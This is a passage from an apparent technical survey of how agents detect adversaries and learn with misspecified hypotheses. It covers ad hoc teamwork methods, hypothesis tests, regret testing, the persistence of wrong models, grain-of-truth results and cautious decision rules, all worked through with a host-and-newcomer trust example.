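AGA did little or no better than guessing when its list had the wrong friendly types. This may be partly because it used a simple model of the impostor, while the real impostor planned its moves by searching ahead. BAE also lost much of its advantage in the small grid when it had to learn about its teammates at the same time. Both results suggest that an agent needs a good idea of how cooperators behave before it can identify an adversary.

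A third method, OEATA-A, stayed exactly at chance. It revises its beliefs about a teammate only when that teammate completes a task, and the impostor never completed any. Alves and colleagues also report, without giving a rate, that OEATA-A often mistakes idle or less capable agents for adversaries because it treats a failure to complete tasks as a sign of hostility. The host makes the same error with a clumsy newcomer.

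No result in this section shows how often agents wrongly class unfamiliar cooperators as adversaries. In the tests by Barrett, Ghosh, Jing and their colleagues, and in the maze study, no partner was hostile and the agents did not have to judge whether one was. In those by Alves and colleagues, every team contained an impostor, and BAE's probabilities for the teammates always added up to one, so it would have had to suspect someone even in a team of honest agents. With four suspects and mostly solo tasks, the three honest teammates together received 65% of the suspicion, but this doesn't show how often the agent would have acted against one of them. To measure that, researchers would need to include teams with no adversary, add cooperators whose behaviour is missing from the agent's list, and let the agent conclude that nobody is hostile.

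## Can an agent tell that all its hypotheses are wrong?

An agent can often tell, but not from the posterior. It has to compare each hypothesis with the evidence separately. Suppose the newcomer has helped in 35 of 50 rounds, and the host considers its usual two types, the 40% adversary and the 95% partner:

| Hypothesis | Average number of helpful rounds | Standard deviation | Position of the actual 35 |
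|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 20 | 3.5 | 4.3 standard deviations above the average |
| Partner | 47.5 | 1.5 | 8.1 standard deviations below the average |

A common rule is to reject a hypothesis if the result is more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the average, which happens about 1% of the time if the hypothesis is true. By this rule the host should reject both types, even though its posterior gives "adversary" a probability of 99.9%.

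The host could have found this out sooner. With a newcomer that helps 70% of the time, a typical record passes the limit for "adversary" after about 18 rounds. With the reactive newcomer, which helps a guarding host in 60% of rounds, the same check would typically lead that host to reject "adversary" after about 40 rounds. The host's suspicion can last forever only because updating by Bayes' rule does not use this evidence.

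### A test for behaviour that changes

Counting helpful rounds works here because both types have a fixed help rate. Most types give different probabilities in every round, depending on what has happened so far, and most standard tests don't allow for this. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed one that does. It has five steps:

1. The agent records the other player's actions. In each round, it also draws an action at random from the hypothesised probabilities, given the real history up to that point. This produces an artificial sequence that really does follow the hypothesis.
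2. One or more score functions measure how well a sequence of actions agrees with the hypothesised probabilities.
3. The test statistic T is the real sequence's score minus the artificial sequence's score, averaged over the score functions and over every stage of the interaction so far.
4. The agent draws further artificial sequences, for example 50, and calculates T for each of them against the first one. This shows how much T varies by chance. The agent then fits a curve to these values.
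5. The p-value is the height of the curve at the real T divided by the curve's greatest height. The agent rejects the hypothesis if this is below a threshold, such as 0.01.

The curve in step 4 is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. T eventually follows an ordinary bell curve, but in the early rounds its distribution can be very lopsided.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three score functions. The first divides the probability the hypothesis gave to the action taken by the probability it gave to the most likely action. The second measures how close the probability of the action taken is, on average, to the probability of an action drawn from the hypothesis. The third compares how often the player took each action with the average probability the hypothesis gave that action.

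With the first score, a harmful act scores 1 under "adversary" and a helpful act scores 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The newcomer's 50 rounds average 0.77, while a typical artificial sequence averages 0.87. T varies about 1.4 times as much as the final score alone, because the first few rounds affect the score at every later stage. If the newcomer's help rate was close to 70% throughout, T is about 3.1 standard deviations from its expected value. The p-value is then about 0.007, so the test only just rejects "adversary" after 50 rounds, though it easily rejects "partner".

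This p-value is the height of the curve at the observed result, divided by the curve's maximum height. The usual p-value is instead the probability of a result at least as extreme. On a normal curve, the height falls to 1% of its maximum about 3.0 standard deviations from the centre, so a threshold of 0.01 would reject a correct hypothesis only about once in 400 tests, compared with once in 100 for the usual p-value.

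The host can also test its whole belief at once. Albrecht and colleagues point out that a set of types, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is also a rule for behaviour. The host acts on this mixture, so its predictions can be wrong even when the list includes the correct type.

### What the test detects and what it misses

In their first experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used players whose action probabilities were redrawn every round, regardless of what anyone had done. They ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each setting, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. Players had 2, 10 or 20 actions. With 50 artificial sequences, most combinations of scores led to the right decision in close to 100% of rounds. With ten sequences, the average was still 90%. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

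The exception was the third score used alone, which rarely led the test to reject wrong hypotheses, because all of these random players take each action about equally often over time. Adding either of the other scores solved the problem, though the test needed much more evidence with the second score when there were many actions.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then tried the test on players that adapt, in the 78 repeated games described earlier. It generally accepted correct hypotheses, but its results with wrong ones were mixed, whichever scores they used, because a wrong hypothesis may differ from the truth only in how the player would respond to actions the agent never takes. When the agent chose its actions at random, it saw more of the other player's possible responses and the results improved greatly, especially for players controlled by decision trees. The test still often failed to reject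 wrong hypotheses about neural networks. Random actions may not explore the networks' behavior well enough, and some pairs of networks had nearly identical action probabilities.

A test can also fail to detect an obvious pattern. *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* (Albrecht, 2016) gives the example of a person who repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. A robot that models the person as choosing from a fixed distribution learns that each move has a probability of one third. It earns nothing on average, although it could win every round, and it never detects that its model is wrong.

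The first two scores would not help the robot, because they give every sequence the same score under the hypothesis that each move has a probability of one third. The third would not help either, because it measures only overall frequencies, which match the hypothesis as closely as possible. A score based on pairs of successive moves would reveal the pattern quickly. If the moves were random, the chance that five in a row would each follow the cycle would be one in 243. So an agent that tests its hypotheses still needs some idea of how they might be wrong.

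### False alarms and delay

The accuracy figures give the share of rounds in which the test's verdict was right. An agent that gives up a hypothesis at the first rejection has a greater risk of error, because every test is another chance for a false alarm. If the host tests a true hypothesis on 100 separate blocks of 50 rounds, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If it instead tests its whole record after every round and never changes the threshold, it will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one, because chance fluctuations sooner or later exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest acting on a rejection only if it persists, and combining p-values with other evidence.

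Another solution is a test that remains valid however often the host checks its record. The host can calculate how probable its record is under each help rate from 0 to 100%, average these probabilities, and divide the result by the record's probability under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. For 35 helpful rounds out of 50, the ratio is about 1,600 for "adversary" and 1.7 million for "partner", so the host can safely reject both. But this test needs more rounds. With a newcomer that helps 70% of the time, the ratio for "adversary" typically reaches 100 after about 34 rounds, compared with 18 for a single test planned in advance.

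Some rejections are correct but don't help the agent, because the rejected hypothesis still leads to the right decision. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that a newcomer is a partner who helps in 95% of rounds, and the newcomer actually helps in 93%. The first kind of check will typically reject this hypothesis after about 800 rounds, although the agent is right to treat the newcomer as a partner. Albrecht's talk lists judging whether a hypothesis is useful, and not just whether it is correct, as an open challenge.

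The host also needs a way to choose an action once it has rejected every hypothesis. Albrecht and colleagues suggest either a new set of types or a default such as maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case. The worst outcome of opening is a loss of two points and the worst outcome of guarding is zero, so a host using maximin guards. It would still treat the newcomer as an adversary, despite no longer believing it was one. The newcomer would benefit from the test only if the host had a better default or a better hypothesis.

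### Choosing the next hypothesis at random

*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) bases a method of learning on such tests. In the simplest version, each player in a repeated game has a single hypothesis about how often the opponent takes each action. The player usually chooses the best response to that hypothesis, but takes every other action with some small probability. From time to time, the player records the opponent's actions over a fixed number of rounds. If those actions would be too improbable under the hypothesis, the player drops it and draws a new one at random from all possible frequencies.

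Foster and Young proved that, with suitable settings, the players' strategies are close to an equilibrium of the repeated game almost all the time. More precisely, for any small ε, at least 1 − ε of the time no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players need no knowledge of one another's payoffs or strategies, not even a prior over them. Unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's result, their beliefs don't have to allow for the truth from the start. They can always return to a hypothesis they rejected earlier.

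In a later paper, *Regret Testing* (2006), Foster and Young explain that the method works by combining search and inertia. Random search eventually brings the players close to an equilibrium. Their hypotheses are then nearly right, so they rarely fail a test and the players stay there for a long time. The players don't know that they have found an equilibrium, and eventually a test wrongly rejects one player's hypothesis and that player starts searching again. But if the tests use enough data, the players spend far longer near equilibria than searching.

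Players can be near an equilibrium and still do badly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium. *Learning to Forgive* (Norman, 2006) showed that two patient players will mostly avoid such outcomes if they are conservative, meaning that they usually replace a rejected hypothesis with a similar one.

In one of Norman's examples, each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, so a single mistake traps them in mutual defection. Each then correctly expects the other to defect, and changes its mind only if a false alarm makes it reject this correct hypothesis. Suppose this happens to one player, and it adopts a similar hypothesis that gives a small probability to the other player starting to cooperate at a certain date. A patient player will then try cooperating at that date, since the other player cannot punish it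 any more than it already does. If the other player happens to adopt the same hypothesis, cooperation can begin and gradually become secure. Once both players follow strategies that forgive mistakes, small changes of hypothesis no longer disturb their cooperation. Escaping mutual defection this way may take a very long time, because the two players are very unlikely to adopt the same hypothesis by coincidence.

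False alarms would also keep the host's suspicion of the reactive newcomer from being permanent. Suppose the host draws a fixed help rate at random, tests it over 200 rounds, and rejects it if the observed rate differs by more than ten percentage points. If it draws a rate above 66.7%, it opens and the newcomer helps about 85% of the time, so the host usually keeps a rate between 75% and 95%. If it draws a lower rate, it guards and the newcomer helps about 60% of the time, so the host usually keeps a rate between 50% and 66.7%. The first hypothesis that passes leads to trust in about 55% of cases and suspicion in the rest. If a guarding host has drawn exactly 60%, that hypothesis fails fewer than one test in 200, so the suspicion can last for tens of thousands of rounds before a false alarm gives the newcomer another chance.

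### Dropping a strategy because it pays badly

A hypothesis of 60% passes these tests because it describes the guarded newcomer perfectly. The host is wrong about how the newcomer would behave if it opened, and comparing payoffs can reveal that error.

Foster and Young's 2006 paper introduces a rule of this kind. A player keeps one strategy for a long block of rounds, but occasionally picks an action at random instead. At the end of the block, it compares its strategy's average payoff with the average payoff of each action it picked at random. If one of these actions did better by more than a set tolerance, the player chooses a new strategy, partly at random; otherwise it keeps the old one. The player never needs to observe its opponent, or even know that it has one. Yet if both players in a game with finitely many actions follow this rule with suitable settings, their behaviour is eventually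 close to an equilibrium of the one-round game at almost any given time.

Suppose a guarding host uses blocks of 200 rounds and gets distracted in 20 of them, so that it opens in about ten. The reactive newcomer helps in 85% of the rounds in which the host opens, which earns the host an average of 0.55 points in each, compared with zero for guarding. With a tolerance of 0.2, a single block has an 82% chance of making the host change its strategy. An adversary that helps 40% of the time would cause the same change in only about 1% of blocks, although opening to it would lose the host about eight points per block. Opening at random barely helped the earlier host, but this rule succeeds because it records the payoffs of the two actions separately.

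A hypothesis can therefore fail a test of fit but pass a test of payoff, or the reverse. With the newcomer that helps in 93% of rounds, the host's hypothesis of 95% eventually fails a test of fit, but opening still has a higher payoff than guarding. With the reactive newcomer, a hypothesis of 60% passes a test of fit, but guarding fails the payoff comparison. *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its players replace hypotheses that fail a test and sometimes replace others to explore, but they explore less often when their payoffs are high. The players converge to a set of approximate equilibria.

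### Do better models replace worse ones?

A Bayesian agent that never tests its list of hypotheses will keep it forever, but other agents might use a different list. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study a large population in which each generation learns from the previous one's results. Models whose users earn more become more common. They ask what happens to a Berk–Nash equilibrium when a few agents start to consider additional hypotheses. The equilibrium resists the change if behaviour can return to what it was.

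They show that an equilibrium persists when hypotheses are added if none of them explains its data better. A self-confirming equilibrium therefore persists whatever hypothesis is added, even the true one, because its predictions already match everything observed.

Giving hosts a longer list of hypotheses can make their mistake harder to correct if the list still omits the reactive type. Suppose all hosts consider only the 95% partner and the 40% adversary, and they all guard. If a few hosts add the reactive type, they will explain the reactive newcomer's 60% help rate much better. They will then open and earn 0.55 points per round, so their model will spread. But if the hosts had already considered every fixed help rate, they would correctly predict the 60% they see. Adding the reactive type would not improve their predictions, and hosts that added it could keep guarding.

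A model that explains the data better may still fail to spread, because it can lead to worse actions. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5. Their income equals their effort plus noise, and the tax on each extra unit of income jumps from 17% to 92% once income passes 5.33. Workers who think that tax is a fixed percentage choose 5, which is too much. A few workers then allow for a rate that rises smoothly with income. Since everyone's income is close to the point where the rate jumps, these workers see a steep rise and assume that it applies to all incomes. They cut their effort to 3. With the example's numbers, efforts of 3, 4 and 5 earn about 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60, so the workers with the better model earn less than the others, and the model dies out.

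Another example shows how a variety of actions helps. A buyer makes an offer for an object worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The object is worth 3.1 more to the buyer than to the seller, but the buyer learns its value only after a sale. The buyer wrongly assumes that a seller's asking price is unrelated to the object's quality. If buyers always offer 2, they get only the two lower-value kinds, which are worth 1.75 to their sellers on average. They then expect to earn 1.90 from offering 2 and 1.85 from offering 3, although offering 3 would really earn 2.27.

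If a few buyers realise that price and quality might be related, they still have no data on the sellers who ask for 3, so they continue to offer 2. If the object is instead sometimes worth one unit more to the buyer and sometimes one unit less, buyers offer 3 when it is worth more to them, which produces the missing data. Buyers who allow for a relationship between price and quality then discover it, offer 3 every time and earn more. By the same reasoning, a group of hosts that differ in how much they lose from a harmful act would produce more varied evidence about newcomers than a group of identical hosts.

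Sometimes people who adopt a new model do badly, but others benefit. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide, which had worked for people with insomnia. Doctors began to prescribe it for morning sickness because of a similarity between the two groups of patients, and it severely harmed unborn children. But the resulting data showed that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, which led to its successful use against myeloma, a type of cancer.

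Small changes to a model are less likely to change an agent's action. If agents have finitely many actions and are at a uniformly strict equilibrium, those who slightly widen their range of hypotheses will choose the same action as before. People seem to prefer small changes. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite a 2022 experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which subjects with evidence they could not explain adjusted their models slightly but typically did not arrive at the correct one.

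### Wrong models that earn more than the truth

In games, a wrong model can spread because it changes how other players respond. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, by He and Libgober, studies this with agents who play in pairs, where models again spread according to the payoffs they bring. One wrong model can invade a population of agents who hold the correct one. It resembles an illusion of control, in which a player thinks the outcome depends only on its own strategy.

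For example, suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both firms know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm thinks its rival's output doesn't affect the price. It believes the price is k minus half its own output, and has to learn k. The rival understands the market and knows how much this firm produces. If the firm produces q, the rival's best response is (12 − q)/2, which makes the price 6 − q/2. The firm therefore learns that k is 6, produces 6 and earns 18, while its rival produces 3 and earns 9. The firm's model is wrong, but it predicts the price correctly, and the firm earns more than it would if both firms knew how the price is set.

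The firm's ability to learn matters here. If demand rose and the price became 20 minus total output, it would learn that k is 10, produce 10 and earn 50. A firm certain that k is 6 would still produce 6 and earn 42, less than the 44.4 it would earn if both firms understood the market. He and Libgober give conditions under which only wrong models that allow some learning can displace the correct one. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), found that a false belief about one feature of a market could be an advantage because it made agents misjudge price elasticity. If the agents already knew the elasticity, the advantage could disappear.

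How well a wrong model does also depends on how many others use it. If both firms in the example had the illusion, each would produce 4.8 and earn only 11.5. In a population of such firms, a newcomer that understood the market would earn 13.0, so the illusion could spread while it was rare but could not take over. He and Libgober show that some other wrong models do badly when rare and well when common, because their users learn more useful beliefs from playing one another.

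A firm with a profitable illusion could lose it by briefly trying other outputs and comparing payoffs. While its rival still produces 3, an output of 4.5 earns the firm 20.25 instead of 18, so under Foster and Young's 2006 rule it would change its strategy. But once the rival adjusted, the two firms would move towards producing 4 each, and the firm would earn only 16.

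## What can be changed so that the false belief does not last?

A host that rejects all its hypotheses still has to decide what to do next. Its designer can give it more hypotheses, change how it updates its beliefs, or change how it acts on them. Each change helps some newcomers but also has a drawback.

### Adding a clumsy partner

The simplest repair is to add a type to the host's list. Suppose the list has a "clumsy partner", which helps in 75% of rounds, alongside the 95% partner and the 40% adversary. The host thinks clumsy partners are rare, so it gives this type a prior of 1% and splits the other 99% evenly between the other two. As before, an open host gains one point from help and loses two from harm, and a guarded host gets zero.

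The KL divergence of each type depends on the help rate the host observes:

| Observed help rate | Partner (95%) | Clumsy partner (75%) | Adversary (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.556 | 0.054 | 0.081 |
| 70% | 0.324 | 0.006 | 0.184 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.433 |

The clumsy partner fits best in every row. The log odds for "clumsy partner" against "adversary" start at −3.90 because the prior odds are 49.5 to 1 against it. If the newcomer always helps 70% of the time, the log odds rise by 0.177 per round, and the new type overtakes "adversary" after about 22 rounds. If the newcomer is reactive and helps in 60% of rounds while the host guards, they rise by only 0.027 per round, and overtaking takes about 145 rounds.

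The host needs a little more evidence before it opens. It must expect help in more than 66.7% of rounds, which requires odds of 3.2 to 1 in favour of "clumsy partner". Reaching those odds takes about 29 rounds with the first newcomer and 188 with the second. The second number varies widely between runs because the two types fit the guarded rounds almost equally well.

The host no longer stays suspicious of either newcomer. While it guards, it collects evidence for the "clumsy partner" type. It expects to earn 0.25 points per round by opening to that type, so with probability one it eventually opens. The steady newcomer then keeps helping 70% of the time, and the reactive one helps 85% of the time. "Clumsy partner" fits both rates best, so the host stays open. It now makes the right choice with both newcomers, although it is still wrong about them. It earns 0.10 points per round with the steady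 one and 0.55 with the reactive one, not the 0.25 it expects.

The prior hardly matters, as long as it is above zero. If the host gave "clumsy partner" a prior of one in a million, that type would overtake "adversary" after about 74 rounds in one case and 486 in the other. The designer can also add the type after the host has become certain of "adversary". If the host then gave the new type 1%, overtaking would take about 26 further rounds in the first case and 170 in the second.

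This change also introduces a new kind of mistake. The host classifies a newcomer as a clumsy partner rather than an adversary if it helps in more than 58.2% of rounds, but opening is only worthwhile above 66.7%. If a newcomer always helps in 60% of rounds, the host becomes sure that it is a clumsy partner and opens, expecting to gain 0.25 points per round, but loses 0.20. The two-type host would correctly have guarded. While the host guards, it cannot distinguish this newcomer from the reactive one, so trusting both is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of the newcomers that behave this way are reactive.

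Adding another type can also undo the repair. If the list also included a type that helps in 60% of rounds whatever the host does, the host would go back to guarding. The "clumsy partner" type gets the host to open to the reactive newcomer only because it overstates how often this newcomer helps a guarded host. A type that reacts to the host would get it to open by describing the newcomer correctly. But if the list contains both the reactive type and the fixed 60% type, guarded rounds never change the odds between them. A host that looks one round ahead then opens only if its prior gives the reactive type at least 27% of the two types' combined probability.

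### Types that adjust to the newcomer

A designer can leave help rates adjustable instead of choosing exact values. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) let each type contain adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate or a level of skill. Without adjustable numbers, an agent would have to store and run 100 copies of a type to allow for 100 settings of it.

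In this method, the agent keeps one estimate of the parameters for each type. After each observation, it selects some types and improves their estimates. It then updates the probabilities of all types by Bayes' rule, using the current estimates. It can improve an estimate by moving it in the direction that makes the latest action more probable, by keeping an approximate probability distribution over the parameter values, or by searching for the values that best explain the whole history.

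If the agent corrects the parameters of only the most probable types, it could become certain of a false one. The true type might look improbable merely because its parameters are still wrong, and the agent would then never correct them. Albrecht and Stone therefore either select types to update at random according to their current probabilities, or favour those whose estimates are expected to change most while still trying the others. A poor estimate could also make an action look impossible under the true type and rule that type out permanently, so they replace probabilities of zero with very small ones.

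Changing a parameter can also require the agent to redo earlier calculations. For example, what a learner has learned so far depends on its learning rate, so an agent that revises its estimate of that rate may have to rerun its model of the learner from the beginning. Albrecht and Stone tested a method for estimating parameters in a game where agents of different skill levels must work together to collect items. Their agent updated the estimate for only one type in each step, and it still completed substantially more tasks than it did with random estimates. The method assumes that the other agent's true type, with some setting of its parameters, is on the agent's list of possible types.

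A model with one adjustable help rate is enough for the steady newcomer, as it was for the earlier host that considered every fixed rate. A model of the reactive newcomer needs one parameter for its help rate while the host guards and another for how much that rate rises when the host opens. The host can learn the first parameter from guarded rounds, but not the second. Once it has learned that the first is 60%, it opens if it expects a rise of more than 6.7 percentage points on average, and that expectation comes from the designer's prior for the second parameter.

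Agents can also start from learned models of behaviour. *The Collaboration Gap* lists earlier work that represents teammates with neural networks or genetic algorithms. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), an agent assigns each teammate a learned model, then revises these models as it watches the teammates act. It uses the models to predict the teammates' actions a few steps ahead and plans around those predictions. The experiments had up to three AI agents working with one human.

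### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can propose types that nobody put on the list. Goel and colleagues implemented such an agent, called Hypothetical Minds, which describes its teammate's strategy in a sentence, predicts the teammate's next action, and chooses an action that complements it. The agent stores every hypothesis with its prediction, a reliability score and the time it was written, and includes the best hypotheses in later prompts. Each planning step takes up to four calls to the language model.

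This is the most open-ended way to widen a list, because any behaviour the model can describe is a possible hypothesis. Unlike the probabilities in a posterior, scores like these can also all be low at once. But an agent that writes a hypothesis to explain the last 50 rounds needs to test it on new rounds, and should not count the original 50 as evidence for it.

Scoring stored predictions also cannot always distinguish between two explanations of a teammate's behavior. "This teammate is lazy" and "this teammate holds back because I am guarding" can lead to the same prediction for the next round, and would then get the same score. To tell them apart, the agent would have to record what each hypothesis predicts the teammate will do if the agent stops guarding, and then stop guarding.

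### Why the list is never quite long enough

The obstacle is deeper if the newcomer is also a learner that chooses its best strategy. The argument behind Nachbar's impossibility results is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

Suppose each player has a list of deterministic strategies and can learn to predict any strategy on it. Let *s* be the first player's best strategy, given its beliefs, and suppose that *s* is on the second player's list. If the lists are reasonably varied, the first player's list should then include a simple variation on *s* that works out what *s* would do next and shows the side of the coin that beats it. Against this variation, *s* would lose every round. But the first player can learn to predict the variation and then win. This contradicts the assumption that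 *s* is the first player's best strategy, so *s* cannot be on the second player's list.

Nachbar's 2005 paper extends this to a large class of repeated games. Making the list longer doesn't help, because that also changes the best responses. The result does not apply to a newcomer that follows a fixed rule. Players may also still predict each other well even if the exact strategy isn't on their lists.

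A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability. This condition is enough for the Kalai–Lehrer result. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also includes the best responses of players who consider the whole class possible. The class of all strategies that a computer could follow does not work, because a computer could not follow the best response to beliefs about all of them.

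Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They let strategies consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will show heads with a probability of more than one half, then show tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Either definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random, with equal chances. The program then shows heads with a probability of exactly one half, in which case the oracle may give either answer.

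Their class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as desired but cannot implement it exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the work and showed that players of a known repeated game converge as Kalai and Lehrer described.

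Even a grain of truth does not guarantee that the host will open. Leike and colleagues note that Bayesian agents in an unknown environment may never learn to act optimally, because they may see no reason to explore. They show that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria. Thompson sampling did not work earlier because the host's belief in a partner kept shrinking. With the reactive type on the list, the odds between that type and a fixed 60% type stay constant while the host guards, so the host keeps drawing the reactive type from time to time. Each time it does, it opens and sees what happens.

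### Learning more slowly than Bayes

The second repair keeps the short list but changes the update rule. Bervoets and colleagues study an agent that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

The weight γ shrinks as the agent gathers observations, for example as 1/n after n observations, but it must not shrink so fast that the agent stops learning. The agent's predictions then provably converge to those of the best-fitting mixture of its hypotheses, not just the best single hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is among them, the agent still finds it.

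For the host with its original two types and the steady newcomer, the best mixture is the one described earlier, with 6/11, or 54.5%, on "partner". At that belief, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of "partner" by 19.5 percentage points after help and lower it by 45.5 points after harm. Help is 2.33 times as frequent as harm, so the two movements cancel on average, and the shrinking weight makes the fluctuations die out. The host needs only 48.5% on "partner" to open, so it settles on opening, which is the right choice.

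The proof treats the updates as an average movement plus random noise. The average movement always improves the fit of the mixture and pushes the agent away from any resting point other than the best one. If γ stays constant, the belief never settles, but if that constant is small, the belief is near the best mixture most of the time.

This repair doesn't work when the newcomer is reactive. While the host guards, the best mixture puts 36.4% of the weight on "partner" and correctly predicts that the newcomer will help in 60% of rounds, so the host keeps guarding. Bervoets and colleagues note that their agent reaches the same result as a Bayesian that considers every mixture of its hypotheses. In this example, those mixtures cover every fixed help rate between 40% and 95%, and the earlier host that considered every fixed rate could get stuck in the same way.

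It also makes the host slow to recognise a real adversary. With a weight of 1/(n + 1), a host that meets the 40% adversary typically still gives "partner" a probability of around 10% after 1,000 rounds, whereas a Bayesian host would put the odds against "partner" at about 90,000 to 1 after ten rounds. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce this delay.

Bayes' rule can also do better than the slower learner at identifying the true state, as opposed to predicting what will happen. In one of the paper's examples, a signal appears two-thirds of the time in the true state, but the agent thinks it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slower learner gives the true state a probability of 7/24. But if the agent's two figures are swapped, so that it is wrong only in degree, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state,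 while the slower learner gives it a probability of only 17/24.

The slower rule must also weight helpful and harmful acts equally. Bervoets and colleagues show that if an agent reacts more strongly to some observations, it learns as if those observations were more frequent. Suppose the host gives each harmful act twice the weight of a helpful one. With the newcomer who helps 70% of the time, the host learns as if the help rate were 0.70/(0.70 + 2 × 0.30), or 54%, and goes back to guarding.

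A better-known alternative, which some statisticians recommend for wrong models, is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power between zero and one. This multiplies each round's contribution to the log odds by the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, the average log odds for "adversary" after 50 rounds with the steady newcomer are 0.7 (odds of about 2 to 1) instead of 7.0. At that point the host is almost never more than 99% sure of anything. But the average log odds still reach 7.0 after 500 rounds. Bervoets and colleagues show that tempering leads to the same final belief as Bayes' rule, so it protects a host that meets the newcomer briefly but only delays the mistake in a longer interaction.

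### Acting as if the model might be wrong

The third repair leaves the hypotheses and Bayes' rule alone and changes the decision. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that fears that none of its hypotheses is right. For each hypothesis θ, it considers other probabilities p for the outcomes and values an action at

min over p of [ average payoff under p + D(p, θ)/λ ]

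where D(p, θ) is the KL divergence of θ from p. The agent therefore prepares for bad surprises, but gives less weight to those that are further from its hypothesis. It then averages these values over its posterior. The number λ measures its concern. At zero the agent maximises its expected payoff as usual, and as λ grows it pays more attention to the worst case.

Lanzani's agent sets λ according to how badly its hypotheses have predicted. It takes the log-likelihood of its data under the best-fitting distribution of any kind, subtracts the log-likelihood under its best hypothesis, and divides the difference by the number of rounds and by a constant c. In the long run, λ equals the KL divergence of the best-fitting hypothesis divided by c. If one of the agent's hypotheses describes the evidence perfectly, λ goes to zero.

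In one of his examples, an agent can bet one point on whether a coin lands heads or tails, or stay out and get zero. It thinks heads comes up either 90% or 40% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. The 40% hypothesis fits better, so a Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses 0.20 points per toss on average. With Lanzani's rule and a c below 0.2, the agent becomes worried enough to stay out. It avoids the loss but forgoes the 0.20 points per toss it could earn by betting on heads.

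Lanzani shows that how quickly the agent loses faith in its hypotheses determines where it can settle. If it is too lenient, it can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern that its hypotheses might be wrong. If it is too demanding, it ends up preparing for the worst outcome that its hypotheses allow. Setting λ in proportion to the average misfit avoids both extremes. In problems where the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does, some value of c lets the agent earn at least nearly as much as its safest action guarantees, and do nearly as well as possible when its hypotheses are nearly right. Rules that are always more lenient or more demanding fail to achieve one of these results in some problems.

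This safety guarantee does little to help a wrongly suspected newcomer. Guarding is the host's safest action and always earns zero, so a host that guards forever already meets the guarantee.

### Does caution make the host more trusting?

In the host's case, caution makes it more defensive. Opening exposes the host to the newcomer and guarding does not, so any concern about the model lowers the value of opening and leaves guarding at zero. For a type that helps with probability h, the value of opening works out as

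−(1/λ) ln [ h e^(−λ) + (1 − h) e^(2λ) ]

For the clumsy partner, this is 0.25 when λ is zero, but it becomes negative once λ exceeds about 0.26.

Caution can therefore cancel the first repair. Suppose the host has all three types on its list and c is 0.1. With the reactive newcomer, the host's concern is 0.54 while it guards and 0.30 while it is open. Both are above 0.26, so it can settle only on guarding. While the host is open, the newcomer helps 85% of the time, more often than the clumsy partner would. But KL divergence increases with good surprises as well as bad ones, so the host guards against a newcomer that treats it better than expected. If c were 0.3, both figures would be below 0.26 and the host would end up open.

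The host can also alternate between guarding and opening. Suppose a newcomer helps in 75% of guarded rounds, as the clumsy partner would, and in 87% of open ones. With a c of 0.1, the host's concern fades while it guards, so it opens. The unexpectedly frequent help then raises its concern until it guards again. In the long run it is open about 60% of the time. Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank's model predicts the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes confident enough to try an aggressive one. The aggressive policy makes inflation more variable than the model predicts, and the bank returns to the conservative policy.

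With other payoffs, caution makes the host less hostile. Suppose the host can strike first, which gains a point if the newcomer was about to do harm and loses one if it was about to help. Leaving the newcomer alone earns zero. The host considers only types that help 90% or 40% of the time, but the newcomer helps 60% of the time. This is equivalent to Lanzani's coin bet, with a strike in place of a bet on tails. A Bayesian host keeps striking the newcomer even though it usually helps, while a sufficiently cautious host leaves it alone.

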